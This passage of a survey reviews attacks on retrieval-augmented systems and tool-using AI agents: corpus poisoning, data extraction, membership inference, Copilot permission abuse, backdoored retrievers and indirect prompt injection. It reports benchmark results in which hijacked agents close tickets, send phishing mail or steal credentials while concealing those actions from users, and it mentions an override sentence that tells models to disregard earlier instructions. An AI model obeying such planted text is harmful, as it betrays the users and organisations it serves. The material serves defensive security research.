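CorruptRAG could not have taken 95% of the places with one text per question, so these figures come from using more texts than its original experiments did. In the medium expansion, the basic version of CorruptRAG fails mainly at the retrieval condition because the new correct passages outrank it. PoisonedRAG still took almost half the places there but succeeded in only 11% of cases, so the competing evidence also weakened its effect on the answer. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG took slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often.

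Returning more passages has a different effect from adding correct ones. On the original corpus, most attacks worked about as well however many passages the retriever returned, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded corpora, the additional passages included correct answers, and most attacks did not become more effective even when the retriever returned more of their own texts. In the medium expansion, however, both versions of CorruptRAG became more effective as the number of returned passages grew.

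These expansions are a favourable case for the defender because the researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen and added correct passages on exactly those. An organisation's own documents may contain much less on a given question. The canteen's closing time probably appears on only one page, and the supplier's manual may be the only document about a machine. Attackers can also look for questions that few documents cover.

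The benchmark included six attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer. Three target particular questions, and the best of them succeeded 87% of the time on the original Natural Questions corpus. The other three are designed to work whenever a trigger word appears in the query. They succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the originally reported results for the last two despite following the published methods. A refusal is easier to notice than a false answer, but it can still keep a safety notice from the people who need it.

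Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% in the original paper to 62% in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model, which they had to change because the PaLM 2 service no longer exists. But the model can't be the whole explanation, because PoisonedRAG reached 69% on GPT-4o-mini in the CorruptRAG experiments with only one text per question. The two studies used different similarity functions, and the benchmark built its own set of target questions.

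The choice of similarity function also affects security. Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product grows with the length of an embedding, which gives an attacker who can optimise a text against the retriever one more way to raise the text's rank. Zhang and colleagues found that systems using the dot product were more vulnerable, especially when the attacker had access to the retriever.

They also compared ten language models from 2024 and 2025. All were vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others, which suggests that training can weaken the generation condition. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The retrieval condition depends on the encoder and the corpus, so a better language model does not change it. The poison also affected agents that retrieve. None of the seven defences gave complete protection.

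### Extracting the corpus through questions

In a confidentiality attack, the attacker asks questions and collects the answers, so they don't need to plant any text. These attacks matter when a system answers from documents that its users aren't allowed to read in full. A public helpdesk chatbot that draws on internal repair notes is an obvious target.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide an extraction query into two parts. One part steers the retriever towards certain passages, and the other asks the model to reproduce what it received. These parts correspond to the two conditions for poisoning, with the user's query now doing the work of the planted text. The attacker repeats the process with new queries and collects the answers A. If D\* is the part of the corpus D that the attacker wants,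 the aim is to maximise

φ(A, D\*) − λ φ(A, D \ D\*),

where φ measures how much of a set of documents the answers cover and λ sets the penalty for collecting the wrong ones. An attacker who wants everything sets D\* = D.

To extract more of the corpus, each query has to reach passages that earlier ones missed. According to Tran and colleagues, an early attack steered the retriever with random pieces of web text, while a later one based its next query on passages it had already extracted. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) estimate which topics the corpus covers and use that estimate to direct their queries. They consider the extraction rates of earlier attacks low.

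With any of these methods, a query can reveal at most the k passages that the retriever returns, so extracting half of a corpus of N passages takes at least N / (2k) queries. With k = 5, that is 1,000 queries for a corpus of 10,000 passages and about 268,000 for the smallest corpus in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Real attacks need more, because different queries often return the same passages and the model may not copy them in full. Small private collections are therefore at much greater risk than large ones.

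Recent attacks come closer to that limit. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing methods to extract half of a corpus. It automatically changes its queries to move away from areas it has already covered, without a second language model to write them. Against five systems with active defences, it was the best attack on four and extracted between 50.7% and 96.3% of the corpus. Simple protections, such as an instruction not to reveal the documents, stopped many older attacks. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) aims to overcome that weakness, so developers can't assume the same protections will stop newer attacks.

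### Testing whether a document is in the corpus

Sometimes a document's existence is itself confidential. If an HR assistant's corpus contains a complaint against a named manager, that manager learns something important just by confirming that the complaint is there. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) separates this kind of attack, called membership inference, from extraction, which recovers the content. In membership inference, the attacker already has the document, or a good guess at its text, and wants to know whether the system has it too.

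The attack works because a RAG system answers detailed questions about a document better when it can retrieve that document. Early versions blanked out words and checked whether the system could restore them. *E-MIA* (2026) instead breaks the document into small facts and turns them into an exam of natural-looking questions, in four formats, with definite right answers. It combines the results into a score, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the document is in the corpus. Because the model might guess a single answer correctly, several questions together distinguish documents in the corpus from those outside it more clearly than one question does.

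A target can still score high without having the document, because its model may know the contents of a famous document from training or find the same facts in another one. Tran and colleagues describe a method that corrects for this by comparing the target with a reference RAG system that lacks the document. If the target answers nine out of ten questions correctly and the reference answers only three, the difference suggests that the target has the document. If the reference also answers nine, the scores don't indicate whether the target has it.

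Membership inference takes far fewer queries than extraction, as few as five in *Five Queries Are Enough*, because the attacker needs to ask about only one document. The questions can also look like normal use, whereas in extraction the attacker asks the model to copy out its context, which few ordinary users have reason to do.

In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) studied systems that retrieve worked examples to show the model how to answer. The attacker sends the opening words of a text and judges from the responses whether the full text is among the stored examples. The attacks still worked when the attacker had only a paraphrase of the text. Combining the outputs of several prompts substantially reduced the leak from the stronger of the two attacks.

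### Document permissions and Microsoft Copilot

Inside a company, the person asking is usually a legitimate user who is allowed to read some documents but not others. A RAG system needs permission to read them all, so for every question it has to check which passages the employee is allowed to see before any passages reach the model. If the retriever skips this check, an employee can get figures from the payroll file by asking an ordinary question about salaries.

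Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission gets a more privileged program to act for them. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies it in Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from company documents. The attacker in the paper is an employee who can save a file to a shared drive but has no special access to Copilot or to anyone else's files.

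A hypothetical clothing company has three employees. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report of rising sales. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants the company to pull out of the region, so she shares a false report of falling sales. When Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot about the region, it presents both reports and links to each. The attack fails because Bob can see the contradiction and has a reason to question Eve's document.

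Copilot retrieved Eve's document but still included Alice's report in its answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues then added text telling Copilot to use only the false report, and Alice's report disappeared from the answer. In another version, the added text stopped Copilot from citing its sources, so Bob could no longer trace the claim. Eve never had permission to alter or hide Alice's report, and it stayed intact on the drive, but for anyone who relied on Copilot the effect was the same as if she had.

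A retrieval system may cache copies of documents to speed up searches, and deleting the original doesn't necessarily delete those copies. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a deleted document could still affect Copilot's answers, and they used the cache to expose confidential content. Fully removing a document from a RAG system therefore means deleting it from every index and cache as well as from the drive.

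The study shows that these paths were open in a widely used product in 2024. It is weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, and Microsoft has had two years to change the product. The problem of matching the system's permissions to each user's also arises outside Copilot, whenever one retriever serves people with different access rights.

### Compromised retrievers

In the attacks described so far, the retriever works as designed and the attacker exploits its ranking rule. An attacker can also tamper with the retriever itself. Many developers download an encoder that someone else trained, so this can happen before they build anything.

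Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, an attack that trains a retriever to behave normally until a query contains a trigger, and then to return the attacker's documents. In BiasRAG, the attacker poisons the encoder's training so that the embeddings of trigger queries land close to those of particular demographic groups and biased ideas. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss these attacks because the testers don't know the trigger. Checking the corpus for texts that rank suspiciously well could also miss them, since the fault lies in the embeddings and the documents can look normal.

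An attacker needs much more power to modify a retriever than to upload a file. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their benchmark, arguing that they are often unrealistic, especially when the retriever is closed-source or from a trusted supplier. They are more realistic when a developer downloads an encoder from an unknown account.

The stored embeddings need protection too. Mu and colleagues list embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs text from its embedding, among the main threats to RAG. Anyone who steals the index may therefore recover part of the corpus without access to the original files. The language model, which the illustrative count left out, is another entry point. In one study that Tran and colleagues cite, researchers planted a trigger during fine-tuning that made the model reveal retrieved documents in up to 94% of attempts.

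### From text to harm

Naive RAG produces text, so a wrong answer causes further damage only when somebody or something acts on it. Eve wants the company to leave the region, but Copilot can't close a sales office. Bob can, and he may first open the source, ask Alice or remember last quarter's figures. The poisoning experiments count an attack as successful once the model gives the false answer. They don't measure how often a reader would act on it, so an attack with a 97% success rate could lead to bad decisions much less often.

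Readers do not always check answers, and a false one can spread. If Bob copies the false sales figures into a planning document and saves it on the shared drive, the retriever may later return his document, which would seem to confirm Eve's. The false claim then has a more senior author and no visible connection to Eve.

A program, rather than a person, may act on a RAG system's answer. Suppose a script queries the system for a supplier's current price every night and copies the result into an order form. Nobody is there to notice a strange figure, so someone who poisons the price can change the amount on the order. But they can't make the script send an email or delete a file, because it always performs the same step.

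Disclosure causes harm as soon as the wrong person reads the text, without any further action. In naive RAG, the answer goes only to the person who asked, provided that the interface displays it as plain text and loads no external content. Extraction and membership inference therefore require access to the system, and an outsider who has only planted a document never sees the answers it affects.

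## Attacks that come with tool use

If the company assistant had no document store or saved notes, nobody could poison its corpus, but its mailbox, web and ticket tools could still return text written by outsiders. If that text reaches the model, the outsider may be able to trigger an action as well as change an answer.

### One injection through the loop

An employee asks this assistant to summarise the day's new tickets, and one of them contains an indirect prompt injection:

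1. The model writes a call to the ticket system, and the software runs it with the employee's access rights.
2. The ticket system returns five tickets. A stranger submitted one of them through the public form, and its text asks the assistant to close another customer's complaint.
3. All five tickets join the model's context as a single observation.
4. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the job and writes a call that closes the complaint.
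5. The software checks that the call has the right format and that the employee may close tickets, and then runs it.
6. The model writes the summary that the employee asked for.

The stranger had no right to close anyone's ticket, but the ticket system's log shows only a permitted user closing one. This is the confused deputy problem again. The check in step 5 compares the call with the employee's permissions but not with the employee's request.

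An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, describe such an attack as a change to a sequence of tool calls. If the user's task needs the calls T, the injection produces a different sequence T′ that contains the attacker's calls A:

T → T′, with A ⊆ T′

In the example, T has one call and T′ has two. An and colleagues see the agent's unrestricted ability to make calls based on injected instructions as a key factor in these attacks. But an injection doesn't always need an extra call. If an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice and planted text changes the account number, the agent calls the payment tool once, as it should, but with the wrong recipient.

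### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *INJECAGENT*, an early benchmark for these attacks. They wrote 17 user requests, each for a different tool that returns text outsiders can alter, such as product reviews or shared notes. Pairing every request with each of 62 attacker instructions gave 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions cause harm directly, for example by unlocking a front door. The other 32 steal data, which takes one tool call to fetch it and another to send it.

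The researchers tested 30 agents. GPT-4, prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when they added a stock sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use carried out the attacker's instruction in about 7% of cases, with or without that sentence.

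When prompted GPT-4 resisted a data-theft attack, it nearly always did so at the first step, which was fetching the private data. It fetched the data 33% of the time, but once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 98% of the time. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest.

InjecAgent gives the model one tool result and examines its next step or two. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, made agents complete whole jobs instead. They simulated an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some of which take up to 18 calls. They then paired each task with every attacker goal for the same environment:

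(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment for changes, such as whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first measure is necessary because an incompetent agent can look secure. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they attempted it. The second measure detects attacks that only disrupt the user's work. Most models scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on it than they did without an attack.

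The original attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and they rarely worked when the attacker's goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers also use the benchmark to compare defences.

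### The 2026 public competition

Developers can train a model to resist a published set of attacks, so a fixed benchmark soon stops measuring what a determined attacker could do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which members of the public wrote new attacks for a share of $40,000. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with government AI institutes from the UK and the US and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

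Each of the 41 scenarios gave the participant control of part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The planted text had to make the agent perform a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of that action.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

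These rates exclude harmful actions that failed the concealment requirement, so they understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those met the requirement.

In the early AgentDojo results, more capable models were easier to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation in the other direction (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded less often, at 4.8%.

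An attack developed on one model often works on others. The organisers took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against every model. The 44 developed on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those developed on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attack texts covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A company therefore gains little by hiding which model its assistant uses.

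The competition was easier than a real attack in that participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But participants could not adapt an attack over several turns, as a real attacker could by email. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most models, which may have made some of them less robust. On the rerun attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

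### System cards

Developers have released stronger models since the competition, with system cards that report the developers' own safety tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a Gray Swan benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. The table adds the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

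| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the figure for 15 attempts would be about 38%. The lower actual figure suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and that repetition helps mostly in those.

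The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The same model's rate was 0.5% in the public competition, where the count included every participant's failed experiments, so an attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the model.

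Safeguards outside the model can change the result even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is less of an advance than it sounds, because Opus 4.8 had also reached zero across 129 environments with the safeguards on and extended reasoning off. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successful attacks in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards.

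TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks coming directly from the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time in tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red but the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the models' ranking depends on who writes the attacks.

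OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the test may be a better measure of the model's resistance to attacks like those in its training than of its resistance to a new attacker. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models did so well on them.

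The competition provides an outside comparison of Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro, which participants had not attacked directly, failed on 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these attacks had already succeeded against at least one model, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary attempts.

Low rates can still add up. At 0.21%, an attacker who gets 10,000 hostile texts in front of agents would succeed about 21 times.

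### Text that is already in front of the agent

All of these tests begin late in the attack. Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has already called the right tool and received the hostile text. In AgentDojo, the researchers know which calls each task needs, so they can place the injection where the agent will read it. In the competition, the hostile text was already in the transcript when the model responded.

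The chance that a real attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(the agent reads the text) × P(the agent obeys | it reads the text),

and the tests measure only the second factor. If an agent obeys 2% of the hostile texts it reads but reads only one in ten of those that attackers plant, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time.

With some tools, an attacker's text is almost certain to reach the model. Anyone can email an employee, and an assistant that summarises every unread message will read the attacker's. A public ticket form is almost as reliable. A web page is less certain because the agent has to visit it, and a planted document has to outrank genuine ones before a retriever returns it. The same model may therefore be much easier to attack through a mailbox than through a document store, even if it is equally likely to follow instructions from either.

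### Tool descriptions

An attacker who can write a tool's description can get text into the model's context without waiting for the agent to read a particular email. Developers usually put the descriptions of all available tools there before the model starts work, and the model relies on them to decide which tool to use and how. Many of these descriptions now come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to an agent.

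*MCPTox* (2025) studies tool poisoning, in which a supplier hides instructions in an otherwise ordinary tool description. The agent may then take the hidden instructions for a necessary step in using the tool. Because the description affects the model's reasoning before any tool runs, a safeguard that only inspects tool results would miss the attack. Earlier work cited in *ToolTweak* (2025) found that one tool's description can also change how the agent uses another tool. A malicious calculator could therefore affect what the agent does with the mailbox, even if the agent never calls the calculator.

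In the MCPTox experiments, attacks written for tool results worked much less well when the researchers moved them into descriptions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, examined this more closely. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed exactly the same text either in a tool's output or in its description. On average, attacks through the output succeeded 37.5% of the time and attacks through the description 31.5%, but the averages hide large differences between models:

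| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A company that tested only tool outputs would choose Gemini-3-Flash as the safer of the two. Changing where the text appeared reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. For most models, testing outputs alone missed little. The higher of a model's two rates exceeded its output rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, largely because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. But a company can't know whether its model is one of the exceptions without testing both places.

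A supplier may also just want the agent to choose its tool over a competitor's. If an agent has hundreds of tools, their descriptions may not all fit comfortably in its context, so some systems use a retriever to shortlist the ones that match the task, and the model then chooses from those. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that uses a tool description crafted to pass both stages. The two stages correspond closely to the retrieval and generation conditions for a poisoned document. On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool always reached the shortlist, and GPT-4o picked it 96% of the time. The researchers had developed the description on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target.

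Retrieval and tool use overlap in this attack. A large tool library is a kind of corpus, so an agent that searches it has a retriever even if it has no documents. A tool-using agent can therefore already have some of the weaknesses that the illustrative count attributed only to naive RAG.

The user may see nothing wrong with the agent's result. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested tool descriptions that tell the agent to finish the user's task and then record each interaction using a logging tool the attacker controls. The tests covered four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and five MCP servers for services such as GitHub and PayPal. In the 18 combinations of model and server that worked properly, the attack's success rate ranged from 63% to 100%. In 16 of them, the agent's completion rate for user tasks changed by less than seven percentage points.

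The attack in this study works only if the user or developer enables the malicious server, the host software shows the server's description to the model, and the permission settings allow the logging call. These requirements are harder to meet than sending an email. But while the server stays enabled, its description can influence every task the agent performs.

### Flaws in the code that connects tools

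Tools can have the same kinds of bugs as other programs. When the model writes a tool call, other code turns the text into a database query, a file path or a system command. If that code does not check the text properly, an attacker who can influence what the model writes may be able to make the tool do something its developer did not intend.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several well-known flaws of this kind. In path traversal, a file name leads the tool outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. In server-side request forgery, the tool fetches an address inside the company's network that an outsider could not reach directly. The most serious is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own program on the machine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models.

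To see the difference from a plain injection, suppose the assistant's tool for saving email attachments accepts any file path. A hostile email could persuade the model to save an attachment over a company configuration file. The developer meant only to let the assistant save attachments and could not have spotted the danger from the list of permitted tools.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating whatever it writes before any software runs it. This is much easier than stopping prompt injection. For example, a programmer can make an email attachment tool reject every path outside one folder, and the tool will enforce that rule even if an email persuades the model to request another path.

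### How permissions set the harm

The model's resistance to injection affects how often attacks succeed, while the agent's permissions largely determine how much damage each successful attack does. One of the InjecAgent instructions is to transfer $3,000. An agent with access to a bank account might send the money, but one that can only read the weather forecast can't, even if it tries to obey.

If the company assistant has all of its user's access rights, hijacking the finance director's copy could do far more damage than hijacking a trainee's, even though both run the same model and have the same attack success rate. The damage also depends on the credentials the tools use. To save time, a developer might connect the ticket tool with an access token that also covers the company's cloud storage. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, such broad tokens let an attacker move from one service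 to another.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. The agents had low-risk tools, such as one that fetches logs, and a high-impact tool that reconfigures network equipment. The attacks arrived in tickets, alerts and chat messages, and half of them used plausible claims, such as a manager's approval, instead of blunt commands. When the software ran whatever tool call the model chose, 82.5% of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action. The three models tested were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so a current frontier model would probably do much better.

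Blocking the configuration tool altogether reduced the rate to 5%. The remaining unsafe actions must have used tools that were still available, some of which can reveal sensitive information. But the block also stopped all the legitimate configuration changes in the benchmark, which were properly approved and part of the job.

An agent with narrow permissions can still cause serious harm. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is about as minor a permission as an email assistant can have, but the user could miss the deadline if the assistant complies.

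## Retrieval as a way to deliver instructions to an agent

Text planted in the company assistant's document store is less certain to reach the model than an email is. If the retriever returns it, however, it reaches an agent that can act in other systems. A compromised RAG system, as Tran and colleagues note, typically just gives wrong answers. This route from the corpus to an unauthorised action is one of the new pairs in the illustrative count.

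### Three conditions for harm

Suppose a supplier adds a line to a manual asking the assistant to close every open complaint about its machines. The line does harm only if the retriever returns that passage, the model writes the call that closes the tickets, and the software runs the call. The chance of this is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(allowed | followed).

This adds a factor for permissions, meaning access rights and any approval step, to the formula for hostile tool output. The formula is exact because each event can happen only after the one before it, but it applies to one planted text and one task. As Mishra and colleagues point out, an agent that searches several times has several chances to retrieve the text, so P(retrieved) has to cover all the searches in a task.

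The numbers in this example are invented. Employees ask the assistant 1,000 questions about the supplier's machines. The retriever returns the planted passage for 30% of them, and the model follows the passage's instructions in 5% of those cases. The software allows 80% of the resulting calls and blocks the rest because some employees don't have permission to close tickets. The chance of harm per question is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.012, or 12 cases in 1,000 questions.

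| Situation | Retrieved | Followed | Allowed | Cases per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original passage | 30% | 5% | 80% | 12 |
| A bare instruction that matches no question | 0% | 5% | 80% | 0 |
| A passage tuned to match the questions | 95% | 5% | 80% | 38 |
| The tuned passage, with a manager approving closures | 95% | 5% | 10% | about 5 |

A test that put the passage straight into the model's context would give a rate of 4% (0.05 × 0.80) for each of the first three rows, while the true rates are 1.2%, 0% and 3.8%. It would greatly overstate the danger from a careless attacker but be nearly accurate for one who knows how to get text retrieved.

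### What existing tests leave out

Studies of corpus poisoning measure only the effect on the model's answer, so they don't consider permissions. The agent benchmarks start with the hostile text already in the agent's context, which sets P(retrieved) to 1.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the ways researchers have guaranteed that hostile text reaches the agent. In one, the user asks for a reply to the latest email, which contains the hostile text. In another, the corpus contains only one malicious text, and in a third, the user's question has to include specially chosen words. These tests show what an agent does with hostile text but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve it.

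Even a test of agentic RAG can skip both retrieval and tool execution. *MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested text poisoning by adding a fixed snippet to the retrieved context, so the snippet never had to compete with other text to be retrieved. Its tests of tool choice recorded the model's decision without running the tool. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes a related gap, in which attacks that need no access to a system's internals mostly target single-step retrieval, while attacks on agentic RAG often assume that access.

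A study of the combined system has to track the same planted text from retrieval to the agent's response. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one paper by a compliance rate from another won't give a reliable estimate of how often the attack succeeds, because both rates depend on the text's wording, and wording that makes a model more likely to comply may make a document rank lower.

### The retrieval barrier

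Chang and colleagues first tested whether a retriever would return a planted instruction. They used 11 public search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and 100 natural questions from each. For every question, they planted one document telling the model to give a fixed answer whatever the user asked. The retriever never ranked the plain version of this document in its top five results.

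Retrieval ranks text by how close its embedding is to the question's. An order to disregard other documents has little to do with a question about, say, a clinical trial, so their embeddings are far apart. An attacker who wants to plant such a command first has to make it relevant. A false claim has an advantage because it is usually about the same subject as the question. In *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024), unoptimised false articles often reached the model and by themselves changed 19.3% of answers to the attacker's version.

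*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* solves this by writing the document in two parts. A short "trigger fragment" serves only to match the expected question, and an "attack fragment" contains the instruction. PoisonedRAG divided its false claims similarly, but here the second part can be any instruction. An automated search finds a string of words that moves the whole document's embedding close to the question's. The attacker needs access to the embedding model through an ordinary paid service, but doesn't need to see the corpus or the model's parameters. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost $0.21 per question.

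On seven of the collections, trigger fragments of five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments) were harder, but fragments of about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80%. The paper's summary of "near-100% retrieval" across all 11 benchmarks therefore slightly overstates the results. The attack also reached near-perfect retrieval on eight embedding models, and larger and newer models were no safer, but Chang and colleagues compared all eight on only one collection, of financial questions.

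The size of the corpus made no visible difference. Competition from genuine documents mattered more. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity between the question and the fifth-ranked genuine document, which is roughly the score the planted document has to exceed. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this similarity averaged about 0.64 and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The poisoning benchmark showed a similar pattern for false claims.

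### One email in a mailbox

Chang and colleagues then gave the planted text to agents that could use tools. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company email, and had a language model write ten questions that the user might ask. For each question, they added one hostile email to the mailbox. In the first system, a single agent could search the mailbox, send mail, list contacts and run Python code. In the second, an orchestrating model passed work to separate agents for retrieving email, handling files, and writing and running code.

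The table shows how often the attacker achieved each goal when the email combined a trigger fragment, a copy of the user's question and the instruction. Each figure is an average over five repetitions.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Pass on an instruction that copies itself | 18% | 64% |
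| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals credentials (single agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that steals credentials (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

The retriever returned the hostile email at least 98% of the time for every goal, so the large differences come from what happened after retrieval. GPT-4o seldom ran the credential-stealing code but readily sent mail to everyone in the contact list. That instruction may have looked less suspicious because sending mail was a normal part of the agent's job. GPT-4o-mini ran the code more often, in up to 26% of single-agent trials with another version of the email.

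The 80% result for GPT-4o with several agents, which the paper's abstract gives as "over 80%", attracted the most attention. In those runs, a routine question about the mailbox ended with the theft of SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a script from a teammate because it saw neither the hostile email nor the user's question. This is plausible, but they also adapted the attack text to the multi-agent system, so the jump from 2% to 80% may not be due to the extra agents alone.

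They also tested the instruction by itself, placed directly in the agents' context. Against GPT-4o with several agents, this succeeded 58% of the time, less often than the full attack through retrieval, even though retrieval adds an obstacle for the attacker. The words that match the email to the question may also make it look relevant to the task, so the model is more willing to follow it. But the results don't establish that retrieval generally strengthens an injection, because the 58% figure varied a lot between repetitions, and with GPT-4o-mini direct placement succeeded more often than retrieval (54% versus 36%).

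In this mailbox, an attacker who could predict the user's question often did not need an optimised trigger. For most goals, an email that repeated the question and then gave the instruction ranked in the top five search results every time, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching. The exception was the self-copying email, which GPT-4o's searches returned only 56% of the time. With several agents, this simpler attack led GPT-4o to steal the credentials in 56% of trials.

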